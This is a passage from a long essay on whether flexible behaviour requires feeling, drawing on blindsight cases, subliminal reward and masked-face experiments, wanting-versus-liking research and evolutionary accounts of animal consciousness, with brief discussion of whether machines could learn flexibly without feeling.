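Patients with blindsight have lost some or all of the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that handles most of the signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in the affected part of their view, yet they can often answer questions about what is there. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips describes the most closely studied patient, GY, who lost his sight on the right side after a traffic accident at the age of eight and walked into lamp-posts as a boy. When experimenters flash a white spot on his right,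 he usually says he saw nothing. But when they make him guess which way something moved there, he sometimes gets almost every answer right.

The discovery began with a rhesus monkey called Helen. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz had removed her primary visual cortex, and a year later she still seemed completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey knew that she still had an intact older pathway from the eyes to the midbrain, the one frogs see with. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls sitting with Helen and offering her treats whenever she tried to respond to him by sight. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around a complex arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts from the floor.

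Her sight was still far from normal. *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (Humphrey, 1974) describes it as "effective, though limited", and suggests that she had kept a sense of the space around her but lost the ability to inspect things closely. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* notes that she couldn't recognise faces or food. When upset or frightened, she stumbled about as if in the dark. Humphrey had a hunch that Helen doubted she could see, but she couldn't tell him whether this was true.

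A patient known as TN could say what he saw. When he was 52, two strokes 36 days apart destroyed his visual cortex on both sides. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* reports that he noticed none of the small white circles shown at 64 positions on a screen. Yet he walked down a long corridor with obstacles in it, according to *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*. Hanover College's teaching material on the case explains that the researchers had told him the corridor was empty and he wouldn't need his cane. He agreed reluctantly, and a researcher followed in case he stumbled. He sidestepped a box and avoided a tripod. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* says that he might in principle have heard echoes from the obstacles, but that the silence of the experiment makes this very unlikely.

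TN also responds to faces that he says he can't see. Young (2025), in *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision*, reports that when a researcher smiled while examining him, TN smiled too. Emotional faces and direct gazes also activated his amygdala, a region deep in the brain that responds to signals important for survival. GY can tell some emotional expressions apart in his blind field. But an unseen face can still cause a felt emotion. TN might have felt pleased or uneasy without knowing why, so his responses don't show that he reacted without feeling.

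### Blind or cautious?

Phillips thinks that patients with blindsight see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. His argument uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well someone can tell a stimulus from background noise and how strong a signal must be before they say "yes".

Suppose an empty screen produces a signal in the visual system that averages 0, and a faint spot produces one that averages 1.5. Both vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious person who says "I saw it" only when the signal exceeds 3 will report about 7% of the spots. Suppose the experimenter then shows an empty screen and a spot one after the other, and asks which screen had the spot. The person only has to pick the stronger signal, and will be right about 86% of the time. So someone could experience the spots faintly, deny seeing almost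 all of them, and still use that faint experience to guess well.

If patients are merely cautious about saying they see something, changing the question should change their answers. In one experiment, GY hardly ever responded to spots in his blind field when told to press a button if he "saw" something. When told to press it if he was "aware" of something, he responded to spots across much of that field. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found something similar with a patient, GR. She seemed to have typical blindsight when she could only say whether she had seen something. When she could choose between no experience, a weak one, an almost clear one and a clear one, her accurate guesses seemed to go with vague experiences.

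Phillips also explains that a patient might be reluctant to call such an experience sight because it seems to lack colour and shape. GY once compared a moving stimulus to "a mouse under a blanket".

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are sometimes aware of something. They doubt that this awareness explains the guesses, because a person can be aware that something is there without being aware of which way it is moving. Their main evidence is an experiment that used weaker stimuli on GY's good side to make him equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was as willing to bet money on his answers on the blind side as on the good side, so general caution is unlikely to explain the difference. But his bets on the blind side were less reliable in distinguishing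 right answers from wrong ones.

Phillips replies that equal accuracy doesn't imply similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from the lamp's position that a traffic light means stop, as reliably as another driver can from its colour. GY might likewise answer correctly on his blind side by using an experience so odd that he doesn't report it. Michel and Lau object that we shouldn't assume such an experience just to explain why he reports none, and they want Phillips to say what else the experience does.

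They also point out that the threshold of 3 in the example could be the signal the person needs before saying "yes" or the signal the brain needs before it produces any experience. The person would give the same answers either way. Phillips thinks his version is simpler and explains better why new instructions change what patients report.

Both sides cite the same patient, SL. Phillips stresses that SL did no better than chance on trials where she reported no experience at all. Michel and Lau stress that she performed at chance overall in four of the five tasks, yet reported awareness more than half the time. Her reports of awareness often had little to do with the feature she was trying to identify.

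More recent observations of TN give Phillips some support. De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna (2025), in *On the bright side of blindsight*, found that he could detect coloured objects, especially red ones, and that he said he was fully aware of the colour. Young describes how TN insisted he couldn't see any blocks on a table, then tried again, said "it's here" and grasped the red one in a single movement. He had to turn some objects over for up to a minute before the colour "pierced" his eye. So at least some of TN's remaining vision seems to be conscious, although years of formal tests had found no sign of this. This doesn't show that he was conscious of the obstacles he avoided in the corridor.

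We can't be sure, then, that blindsight is ever completely without experience. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that some patients can use visual information much more effectively than we would expect from their awareness of it.

### What patients do without being asked

Even if blindsight is entirely unconscious, patients seldom use it unless someone prompts them. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that thirsty patients won't reach for a glass of water in their blind field. Phillips calls this example fanciful, because a patient who can't make out shapes couldn't recognise a glass anyway. DB, the first patient in whom Weiskrantz studied blindsight, could tell an X from an O but not a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

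Phillips adds that people who doubt that anything is there won't reach for it, even if they faintly experience it. We also don't act on everything we experience, such as the hum of a computer fan. These are good reasons not to treat a lack of spontaneous action as proof that blindsight is unconscious, but that lack still makes blindsight less flexible. TN's walk is the most impressive example of blindsight in people, and he made it because researchers asked him to. In everyday life he uses a stick and needs someone to guide him, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*.

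After years of practice, Helen used her remaining sight much more freely than the patients do, but unlike them she couldn't report whether she was aware of anything. We therefore have no clear case of someone who denies seeing things but still responds to them as flexibly as a healthy animal would. Guessing a direction of movement also shows much less flexibility than giving up a habit when its reward loses value.

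Blindsight has a more basic limitation as evidence about affect, because a subject without visual awareness still has feelings. Helen worked for treats and could be frightened. TN was reluctant to walk down the corridor and presumably didn't want to fall. Someone who thinks flexible behaviour depends on affect can accept that TN avoided obstacles without being aware of seeing them, and say that his feelings gave him a reason to avoid them. To test that view in people, we need cases in which the evaluation itself is unfelt.

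### Hidden faces and a fruit drink

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, looked for unfelt evaluation in 39 students. The students first rated how thirsty they were, then judged whether faces were male or female. Another face appeared for 16 milliseconds just before each of these. The eight hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the group. In a later test, the students did no better than chance at picking out the hidden faces.

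After the eight faces, the students rated their mood on a scale from −5 to 5 and received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink, in either order. The table gives the estimates for students who were one standard deviation thirstier than average.

| Hidden faces | Drink poured | Drink consumed | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.3 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.0 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.7 |

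Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after being shown happy faces as after angry ones. Their mood did not differ reliably, and the small differences were in the wrong direction to explain the drinking. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty.

In a second study, 29 other students took a single sip and rated the drink. Those who rated it straight after seeing the hidden faces would pay 37 cents for a can if the faces had been happy and 19 cents if the faces had been angry. Among those who filled in a mood questionnaire first, the difference disappeared. Thirsty students also wanted more of the drink after happy faces, about half a cup compared with a sip or two. Answers to a 20-item questionnaire, which included "excited", "irritable" and "afraid", showed no reliable change in how they felt.

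These are large effects from small groups. In the first study, about 13 students saw each kind of face, and the price difference in the second depends on the students who rated the drink first. When Winkielman and colleagues repeated the procedure later in the same sessions with the opposite expressions, they found no effects. They suggest that the students had got used to the faces or that a first impression is hard to reverse. Other experiments have since found that hidden faces can influence judgments and decisions. These findings make the general idea more plausible, but they aren't replications of the drinking result.

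Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a change in mood. But even if mood stayed the same, the hidden faces may have changed how attractive the drink felt to the students. The mood questions asked how the students felt, not how attractive they found the drink. The students in the second study could report wanting more of it, so that part of the evaluation may well have been conscious, although they apparently couldn't notice the reaction to the faces that made them want more.

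The effect also depended on thirst, which the students could feel, so an unfelt reaction may have strengthened or weakened a felt desire rather than replaced it. The studies do not show that feeling has a complete unfelt counterpart, which Pober relies on in his reply to Veit, because changing how much people drink and pay is only part of what a feeling does.

*What is an unconscious emotion* (Berridge and Winkielman, 2003) had described this kind of effect as unconscious "liking". But in the 2005 studies, the faces changed how much students drank, how much they wanted and how much they would pay, without changing how delicious they found the drink. That looks more like a change in motivation than in enjoyment.

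### Rewards and cues nobody notices

Psychological work on reward comes closer to the learning that animals rely on. In an experiment published in 2007, Mathias Pessiglione and his colleagues had people squeeze a handgrip for money. A picture of a pound or a penny flashed on a screen to show the stake, and a harder squeeze earned a larger share of it. People squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture was too brief for them to say which coin it was. Pober cites work by the same group in which larger unseen rewards also increased skin conductance and activity in a part of the brain associated with motivation.

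The size of a reward can apparently affect a person's effort even when they don't know the size. But the participants knew they were playing for money and had already learned that a pound is worth more than a penny, so the picture only had to activate that learned value.

In a 2008 experiment, Pessiglione and his colleagues tested whether people could learn a new value without awareness. An unfamiliar symbol flashed between images that hid it, and the person chose between a risky response and a safe one. The risky response won money after one symbol and lost money after another. The participants said they couldn't see the symbols, but they gradually took the risk more often after the winning one. Activity in the striatum also followed the values and errors calculated with a reward-prediction-error model.

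Skora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2021. In their experiments, people learned which responses to make when they could see the cues, but not when the cues were hidden. They later ran a preregistered replication of Pessiglione's experiment. With the original method, people again seemed to learn, but the researchers couldn't establish through a separate check that all of them had been unaware of the symbols. They then adjusted the display to each person's eyesight, asked about awareness on every trial, and excluded trials on which people had noticed something. This time they found evidence that people had not learned unconsciously.

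The second version is the better test, because a few glimpses of a symbol could be enough to learn what it means. Its result makes the original much less convincing as evidence of learning without awareness, but it doesn't show that such learning is impossible. Hiding a symbol makes it harder for the brain to process as well as harder to notice, and a robot with a blurred camera would also learn more slowly. The learning may have failed because the signal was too weak, whether or not awareness has a role of its own.

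This dispute matters more than the one over blindsight because it concerns how people learn what to do. An animal that can't learn which actions are rewarded in which situations will fail at reversal learning and many other tests of flexibility. The dispute also comes closest to Panksepp's challenge to his critics to show that rewards and punishments typically work unconsciously in people.

However, neither result would settle Panksepp's claim. The symbols were hidden, but the participants could see whether they had won or lost, and they may have felt pleased or disappointed each time. If they did learn the value of the unseen symbols, they could have learned it through those feelings. If they didn't, the cause could be that they were unaware of the symbols, rather than a lack of affect.

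A better test of Panksepp's claim would reverse the arrangement, with cues people can see and rewards they don't feel. Researchers could deliver nutrients directly into the gut, as they have done with rats. If people came to choose the action that brought the nutrients, and noticed no difference in how they felt, that would be good evidence that people can learn from a reward they don't feel. If they failed to learn, we would still have to check that the nutrients had reached the brain's learning system.

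### "Wanting" without "liking"

Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the reaction to having it. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper, summarises the evidence that different networks deep in the brain produce them. When researchers stimulate one area in rats, the animals lick their lips more over their food but don't eat more of it. Suppressing the area reduces this reaction without changing how much they eat. Stimulating another area makes rats eat more and work harder for food, but they show no more sign of enjoying it. "Wanting" can also change naturally, before any new experience of the reward, as it did when Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats approached a lever they had learned to avoid.

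Human patients have shown a similar separation. In some older studies, patients could press a button to stimulate sites near the striatum, and they pressed it almost continually. They showed little enjoyment and reported no pleasure, and mostly felt an urge to press the button again. Researchers had at first thought they had found a pleasure centre.

Late-stage drug addiction can have the same character. An addict may feel a powerful urge to take a drug yet neither expect nor get any pleasure from it. *Liking versus Wanting* points out that this is more than a habit, because the addict can make elaborate plans to get the drug and will take it in an unfamiliar way if the usual one isn't available. By the standards of the outcome devaluation test, this behaviour is goal-directed, at least in its choice of means.

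These cases are a bigger problem for Cabanac's view that pleasure determines what we choose than for the broader claim that flexible behaviour needs affect, since affect includes unpleasant feelings. An addict who expects no pleasure can still crave the drug, grow anxious when it is out of reach and look forward to relief. In rats, we can measure "liking" from facial expressions, but we can't tell from a face that shows no pleasure whether the rat feels an urge.

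*Liking versus Wanting* separates the motivation from the distress. On its account, "wanting" is a goal, much like an intention, and not a feeling. The distress comes later, when something blocks the goal. The paper's example is someone who takes a break from writing to play solitaire, decides to stop after one more game, and then starts another. The player is bored, expects no enjoyment from winning, and would be happy to go back to work.

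That description is plausible and familiar, but boredom is also a feeling, and the player may have a slight urge to win that is easy to overlook. In addiction, the goal and the craving occur together, so we can't tell from the behaviour which keeps the addict searching. Stronger evidence would be a person who pursued a new goal flexibly while reporting no pleasure, urge or discomfort at any point.

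### When people report nothing

Such a person might still feel something. Phillips and Block, who debate whether unconscious perception exists, discuss how a cautious person can deny seeing something they consciously saw. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* describes how people who aren't sure whether they saw something tend to say they didn't, and how sceptics use this to explain away evidence for unconscious perception. Feelings could go unreported in the same way. A student whose mood improved slightly after the happy faces might have chosen the same number on the mood scale as before.

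People can also report experiences they did not have. Michel and Lau suggest that patients with blindsight might learn to notice their own eye movements, conclude that something must be there, and say they are aware of it. Someone who has just drunk a whole cup might similarly conclude that they enjoyed it.

Researchers can reduce these errors by asking straight away, offering more than two answers and checking awareness on every trial, as Skora and colleagues did. They can also look for signs that don't depend on what people say. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) note that reports about the blind field can be unreliable, and propose eye measurements as a marker of awareness. But to learn which eye responses accompany awareness, researchers must first study people whose reports they trust. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* argues that improved measures won't resolve the dispute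 over blindsight without agreement on how caution and sensitivity relate to consciousness.

A more radical possibility is that part of the brain has feelings the person can't report. The psychologist Boris Sidis proposed something like this in 1898, when he took people's successful guesses about faint stimuli as evidence of a "secondary subwaking self". A person's reports can't rule out a second self that is unable to report its feelings. But if we allow for one whenever a person denies feeling anything, no experiment on people could count against the claim that flexible behaviour needs affect.

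Panksepp can't easily make that reply, because he relies on what patients say when surgeons stimulate their brains. He could reasonably give more weight to a patient who reports a strong feeling than to one who reports none, since people can overlook a feeling more easily than they can invent an intense one. A report of no feeling should count for more when the effect on behaviour is large, because a feeling strong enough to cause that effect ought to be hard to miss. This is the best argument Winkielman and colleagues have for believing their thirsty students' reports, and it would be stronger if the experiment had included more thirsty students.

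## Whether flexible behaviour and feeling evolved together

Most animals can't report their feelings, but some biologists and philosophers think that the history of animals links flexible behaviour to feeling anyway. In the Cambrian period, when Veit also thinks feeling began, several kinds of animal developed complex brains and started to learn in more flexible ways. If feeling appeared at the same time, and did so in more than one line of descent, the two may depend on each other. The argument has six steps:

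1. Early animals relied on reflexes and simple kinds of learning.
2. In the Cambrian or later, three groups evolved complex brains and flexible learning: the vertebrates, the arthropods (such as insects, spiders and crabs) and the cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid).
3. Animals that learn flexibly have feelings, and their simpler ancestors had none.
4. The three groups evolved their complex brains separately, so flexible learning and feeling appeared together three times.
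5. Two things that repeatedly appear together, and never apart, probably depend on each other.
6. So flexible behaviour and feeling belong together, and anything that behaves as flexibly as an animal probably has feelings.

The biologists who defend the early steps are mostly more cautious about the last one, and some of them leave machines out altogether.

### Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria

In *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, Feinberg and Mallatt (2020) divide the history of consciousness into three levels. The first is life itself. The second is the nervous system, including the simple "core brains" of worms and sea slugs, which control reflexes, rhythmic movements and internal body functions. Feinberg and Mallatt think animals at this level feel nothing. A foraging roundworm can follow smells and tastes to its food, but if it loses them, it can only search around until it finds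 them again.

The third level is complex brains, with elaborate senses, selective attention and much two-way signalling between regions. Feinberg and Mallatt date the first such brains to between 560 and 520 million years ago, and connect them with an arms race that began when animals started to hunt each other. They list behavioural flexibility among the benefits of consciousness, partly because an animal that ranks what it senses as good or bad can more easily decide what to do.

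In *Debunking a myth*, a paper against the idea that plants are conscious, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) use learning to work out which animals have affect, but they don't count most learning as evidence. An isolated spinal cord can learn that one stimulus signals another, and a rat's severed cord can learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock. They assume that the cord isn't conscious, and so conclude that simple operant (instrumental) learning can't be a sign of feeling. They therefore require an animal to learn a new action that uses its whole body, as when a rat learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. They regard this as "double" evidence of emotion, because the rat is first attracted to the food and later acts on its memory of it. All vertebrates, all arthropods and the cephalopods meet this requirement.

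The same three groups meet a second criterion, for conscious images of the world, which requires the brain to map the body and its surroundings using several senses. Mallatt and colleagues illustrate the use of such maps with an experiment by Tarsitano and Jackson. A spider on top of a cylinder could see prey on one of two perches. To reach it, the spider had to climb down to the ground, where it could no longer see the prey, and choose between two winding routes. The prey was inside clear plastic, so there was no scent to follow. The spiders usually took the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one, although they had never seen the apparatus before. Mallatt and colleagues call this conscious behaviour. The spiders needed a stored representation of where to go, but the experiment doesn't show whether they experienced it.

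Feinberg and Mallatt start from the premise that complex learning indicates affect. Mallatt and colleagues call this an assumption, and Mallatt (2021), in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, calls it a premise that later discoveries could refute. The main reason for it is that, in people, learning from rewards and punishments goes with good and bad feelings. In *Subjectivity "Demystified"* (2019), Feinberg and Mallatt add that an animal whose complex behaviour shows that it remembers a reward must have felt that reward.

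Learning from a reward doesn't show that an animal felt it. The animal needs to register the reward and store something about it, and the program that learned the values of a light and a tone did both. The rat's spinal cord also stored something about its shocks, since it later relearned the response faster. Feinberg and Mallatt exclude the cord because its learning is too simple. That is reasonable if simple learning can happen without feeling, but they then need to explain why more complex learning can't. Walking to a lever takes more coordination than holding up a leg, but it isn't obvious why coordination should need feeling.

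Sea slugs have a circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive, prompts them to approach or withdraw, and strengthens their memory of whatever was important. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, quotes Feinberg and Mallatt's suspicion that this circuit "may have too few neurons to produce true, affective, experiences". Elsewhere, they tentatively suggest that a conscious brain needs more than 100,000 neurons. If they are right about sea slugs, unfelt signals can support evaluation, motivation and learning, and the remaining question is how much more such signals could do in a larger system. We can't answer that from neuron counts without another way to find out which brains feel.

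### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka reach almost the same list of animals using a more detailed method, borrowed from research on the origin of life. The chemist Tibor Gánti had avoided arguing over the definition of life by listing features that most scientists would accept as together sufficient for life, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. He then looked for a single ability that required all of them and settled on unlimited heredity, the ability to produce an open-ended variety of descendants, which DNA gives to life on Earth.

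Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, give a similar list for minimal consciousness, the simplest kind of experience. A minimally conscious animal:

- perceives things as wholes with distinct parts, such as an apple that is red, round and fragrant
- gives the same thing different values in different conditions
- attends to some things and ignores others
- represents the world, its body and how they are related
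- holds on to what it perceives for a while and connects events over time
- controls its movements flexibly
- distinguishes itself from the world, from a stable point of view
- makes information from perception, memory and evaluation available across its brain.

They think unlimited associative learning is the single ability that requires all eight. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) defines it by five features, which the table illustrates with an imaginary bee.

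| The animal can | Example |
|---|---|
| Learn about a combination of features | Sugar is in the blue, square, lemon-scented feeder, not in ones that share only some of these features |
| Learn about things that are new to it | The bee has never met such a feeder, and no instinct draws it there |
| Learn across a gap in time | The sugar arrives a few seconds after the feeder has gone |
| Build on what it has learned | A flash that comes before the feeder becomes attractive too |
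| Revise values quickly | The bee stops visiting when the sugar loses its value |

The learning is "unlimited" in the sense that no animal could live long enough to learn every possible link. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten scents and ten sounds make 10,000 combinations. If any combination can signal any other, there are 100 million links to learn, and an animal that learned one every minute would need about 190 years.

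According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, this takes a brain with separate systems for sensing, moving, remembering and evaluating. The systems have several levels, send signals in both directions, and meet in a central unit that combines their results. This architecture closely resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information conscious in people. Jablonka and Ginsburg say that the processes in it constitute minimal experience, rather than producing it as a further effect, much as interacting chemical processes constitute life.

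An animal with the architecture may have feelings before it can show the learning. Human babies feel hunger long before they have stored enough memories to pass the tests, and Jablonka and Ginsburg count them as conscious because they are born with brains that evolved for such learning. So failing the tests isn't evidence that an animal feels nothing. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, a reply to commentators, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka decline to add a marker for the absence of consciousness.

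The evidence about which animals pass is also incomplete. Birch and colleagues report that rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish had each shown several of the abilities, but only in separate experiments, as far as they knew. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new combinations of sights and build on what they have learned about smells, but these abilities might come from different mechanisms, each too limited to count. Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods and some cephalopods have the full set and that sea slugs do not. In an earlier paper with Zohar Bronfman, *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, they thought some land snails might have it too.

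*Consciousness in Jawless Fishes* points out that the two teams reach the same conclusions using different markers. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because both teams infer affect from advanced learning. Mallatt even prefers Ginsburg and Jablonka's definition to his and Feinberg's original one, which he calls rather vague.

None of the eight features mentions pleasure or displeasure. The closest is giving things different values in different conditions, but such evaluation may or may not be felt. Programs already described can do some of what the imaginary bee does. The one that learned about the light also came to value a tone that preceded it, and Keramati and Gutkin's planning agent could revise the value of food as soon as its needs changed. Jablonka and Ginsburg could reply that feeling arises only when one system has all the abilities, but, like Solms, they would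 then have to explain why combining them produces feeling. They admit that "some gap" remains between the experience itself and any description of behaviour and brain activity, and say that their description is as close as biology can get.

### Goals that only conscious animals have

In their 2025 paper, Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that consciousness gave animals a new kind of goal, which is to satisfy needs that they feel and to seek out the sights, sounds and smells that signal satisfaction. They hold that a bacterium has needs without wanting anything.

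Jablonka and Ginsburg give the example of a thirsty antelope at a water hole full of predators. It feels relief many minutes before the water has restored its salt balance, so it can stop drinking and leave. Another example is a badly injured animal that feels no pain while acute fear drives its escape. In both cases, what the animal feels temporarily separates from the state of its body, and Jablonka and Ginsburg say that its behaviour would be inconceivable without this separation.

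The separation is useful, but it requires only that the brain keep its own estimate of the body's state. An agent that estimated the effect of water from sensations in its mouth, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, would leave the water hole just as early. Ignoring an injury during an escape requires a rule about priorities. Jablonka and Ginsburg also suggest that exploring feels good because animals that explore learn more. This may well be true of animals, but a program that adds a bonus for rarely tried options explores for the same benefit.

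Jablonka and Ginsburg also think that conscious animals have left visible traces on other species. Bee orchids imitate female bees well enough to attract males, and some stick insects imitate crumpled leaves and rock gently in a breeze. The male peacock spider raises two brightly coloured flaps, waves a pair of legs and vibrates, and the female may eat him if his display fails to impress her. Such patterns could evolve only if something distinguished good imitations and displays from bad ones. Jablonka and Ginsburg call this process mental selection and treat it as a separate category between natural selection and selective breeding by people.

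The examples are good evidence that animals make fine discriminations, but they are evidence of feeling only if we already accept that such discrimination requires it. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge this when they say that the conclusion follows "on our theory". If a camera-controlled machine pollinated only the orchids that looked most like bees, the orchids would come to look more like bees over many generations, whether or not the machine felt anything.

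### What the biologists say about machines

Birch and colleagues offer their marker only for living organisms. They accept that people may be able to build an AI system that achieves open-ended learning with few or none of the eight features. They argue that such a system wouldn't be a counterexample, because it would owe its existence to conscious designers. They compare it to a computer virus, which copies itself without being alive but could not have existed in a world without life.

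This is a fair defence of the marker as a way of dating consciousness. If open-ended learning could first arise only in conscious animals, finding it in a fossil lineage would still show that consciousness had evolved by then. But engineers are conscious designers, and they want to know whether they can build a flexible learner that feels nothing. Birch and colleagues concede that this may be possible.

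Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) are less permissive. In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?*, they argue that a machine capable of learning in any domain would need the same kind of architecture as an animal and great sensitivity to its environment. It would also need an "ultimate value", such as its own persistence, that gives all its behaviour a shared context, and it might need soft materials and a body that develops along with its behaviour. They think such a robot would bring engineers closer to a sentient machine. But an ultimate value needn't be felt. In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg themselves reject the view that a living thing must experience whatever has value for it. They also remark that learning machines are fairly easy to build but no sentient machines exist.

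Feinberg and Mallatt disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. According to Mallatt, Feinberg insists that consciousness requires life. Mallatt allows that a very advanced machine might be conscious, but it would have to find its own sustenance, survive in nature, reproduce, and adapt over generations. He didn't expect such a machine for perhaps thousands of years. A machine that couldn't reproduce could still forage, escape and change its goals as well as a mouse, so we can't infer what flexible behaviour requires from these conditions for consciousness.

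### Three lineages and one assumption

Feinberg and Mallatt have a good reason to treat vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods as separate cases, since their last common ancestor seems to have been a simple worm without a brain. If flexible learning and feeling had appeared together in all three groups, that would be impressive evidence that the two are linked. But nobody has observed feeling in an arthropod or a cephalopod independently of its behaviour and its brain. Researchers find complex learning in an octopus, infer that the octopus feels, and then count it as a case where learning and feeling go together. Because they infer the feeling from the learning, they would count the octopus this way even if it felt nothing.

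One theory holds that flexible learning always comes with feeling, and another holds that only vertebrates feel anything. Both are equally compatible with bees and octopuses learning flexibly, so discovering that they do gives us no reason to prefer either theory. An independent sign of feeling could give us a reason. For example, a sign might occur in 90% of animals that feel and 20% of those that don't. The chance of finding it in both arthropods and cephalopods would then be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if both groups feel and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if neither does, so finding it in both would favour the first theory by about 20 to 1.

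The best candidates for such a sign are features of the brain. In people, consciousness seems to go with extensive two-way signalling between regions, and Feinberg and Mallatt find such signalling in all three groups. This gives their view some support from outside the learning experiments, but the support is limited because they compiled most of their list by first deciding which animals are conscious and then looking for what those animals share. Animals with complex behaviour would probably need elaborate senses, good memories and well-connected brains even if they felt nothing. Mallatt proposes testing whether the features vary together in borderline animals, such as some land snails and certain marine worms with well-developed eyes, but this would not show whether feeling varies with them.

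The dates are open to dispute for the same reason. Veit thinks unlimited associative learning is too demanding as a marker of feeling, so feeling may be older than Ginsburg and Jablonka suppose. If he is right, feeling came before fully flexible learning. Humphrey thinks the marker isn't demanding enough. In his view, such learning shows that information is widely available in the brain, while feeling evolved later and only in some birds and mammals. This would mean that fish and insects have been learning flexibly for hundreds of millions of years without feeling. Both views imply that flexible learning and feeling evolved at different times.

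Even if vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods all feel, we can infer little from their history about what a designer has to do. All three also have DNA, digest food and grow from eggs, and nobody concludes that a flexible machine must do the same. They all evolved brains from neurons inherited from a common ancestor, and evolution could only modify bodies that already worked well enough to survive. They are therefore a small and biased sample of the possible ways to produce flexible behaviour. Similarly, Mallatt suggests that consciousness may be like flight, which an aeroplane achieves more simply than a bird. If engineers might find a simpler way to produce consciousness, they might also find a way to produce flexible behaviour without it.

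### Was feeling a by-product?

Mikhalevich accepts that consciousness evolved but questions whether it evolved because it was useful. Many theories explain consciousness by the benefits of valence, which helps animals choose, learn and stay alive. But even if these benefits are real and natural selection favoured animals with better valence signals, consciousness might have accompanied those signals without contributing to the benefits.

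Mikhalevich imagines a quirk of development that made every bird's feathers blue. Every wing would then be blue, but red wings would fly just as well. If a trait consists of the features that evolution selected for the same function, the colour would not be part of the trait that enables birds to fly. In the same way, every valenced state on Earth could be conscious without consciousness having helped any animal to survive.

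The answer depends partly on what valence is. If it represents value, as Carruthers believes, it can occur without being felt. Consciousness could then be a side effect of valence, or contribute separately to the same function. Consciousness could also have started as a side effect and become useful later, as feathers may have first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. If valence is a felt quality, it can't occur without consciousness, but Mikhalevich points out that defenders of this view still have to show that the feeling helps valence perform its function.

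Those who think feeling has a function could reply that it affects behaviour and isn't merely a by-product. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, point out that natural selection can act only on what makes a difference to behaviour. If pain has to be painful for an animal to learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, an animal without that feeling would return and be hurt again, and selection could act on the difference. A defender could go further and say that feeling is the evaluation itself, in which case nobody could remove the feeling and leave the evaluation in place. This is the best reply to the by-product argument, though anyone who gives it has to explain why a sea slug's or a simple program's evaluation isn't felt.

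Defenders of the by-product view can answer that unfelt evaluation already seems to do much of what feeling is supposed to do. Bacteria approach some chemicals and avoid others, and few people think they feel anything when they do. Whenever someone proposes a further function for feeling, such as comparing options or learning a new action, we can ask whether a richer unfelt signal would serve it too. Feinberg and Mallatt's argument that consciousness must be useful because it uses so much energy doesn't help much against this view. The energy they describe goes to running a complex brain, and an animal would need it for the evaluation and learning alone. But Mikhalevich points out that defenders of a by-product explanation also have to explain how the useful trait brings the useless one with it, which nobody has done for feeling.

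Even if feeling is only a by-product, every flexible animal will feel if complex evaluation in a brain always brings feeling with it. The first four steps of the argument could then all be true. Engineers would not need to design feeling, because it wouldn't contribute to the behaviour, but they might produce it by accident. Mikhalevich says that if valence and consciousness always went together in animals, we would have some reason to suspect the same of AI, although further evidence could overturn it. The strength of that reason would depend on whether the link came from evaluation itself or from something peculiar to living brains.

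### Helpful without being necessary

Jonathan Birch, who worked with Ginsburg and Jablonka on their marker, defends a more modest claim of his own in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020). His facilitation hypothesis holds that perceiving something consciously, compared with perceiving it unconsciously, helps an animal with a cluster of mental abilities concerning that thing. He intends the hypothesis to be compatible with many theories of consciousness.

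Suppose 90% of people learn a rule when they can see the cues and 30% learn it when the cues are hidden. Conscious perception would then help with learning but not be necessary for it. If nobody learned from hidden cues, the result would fit both the claim that conscious perception helps and the claim that it is necessary. The facilitation hypothesis also allows that some learning needs no help from conscious perception. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites evidence that people can learn a surprising amount from stimuli they don't consciously perceive, and can learn to fear those stimuli.

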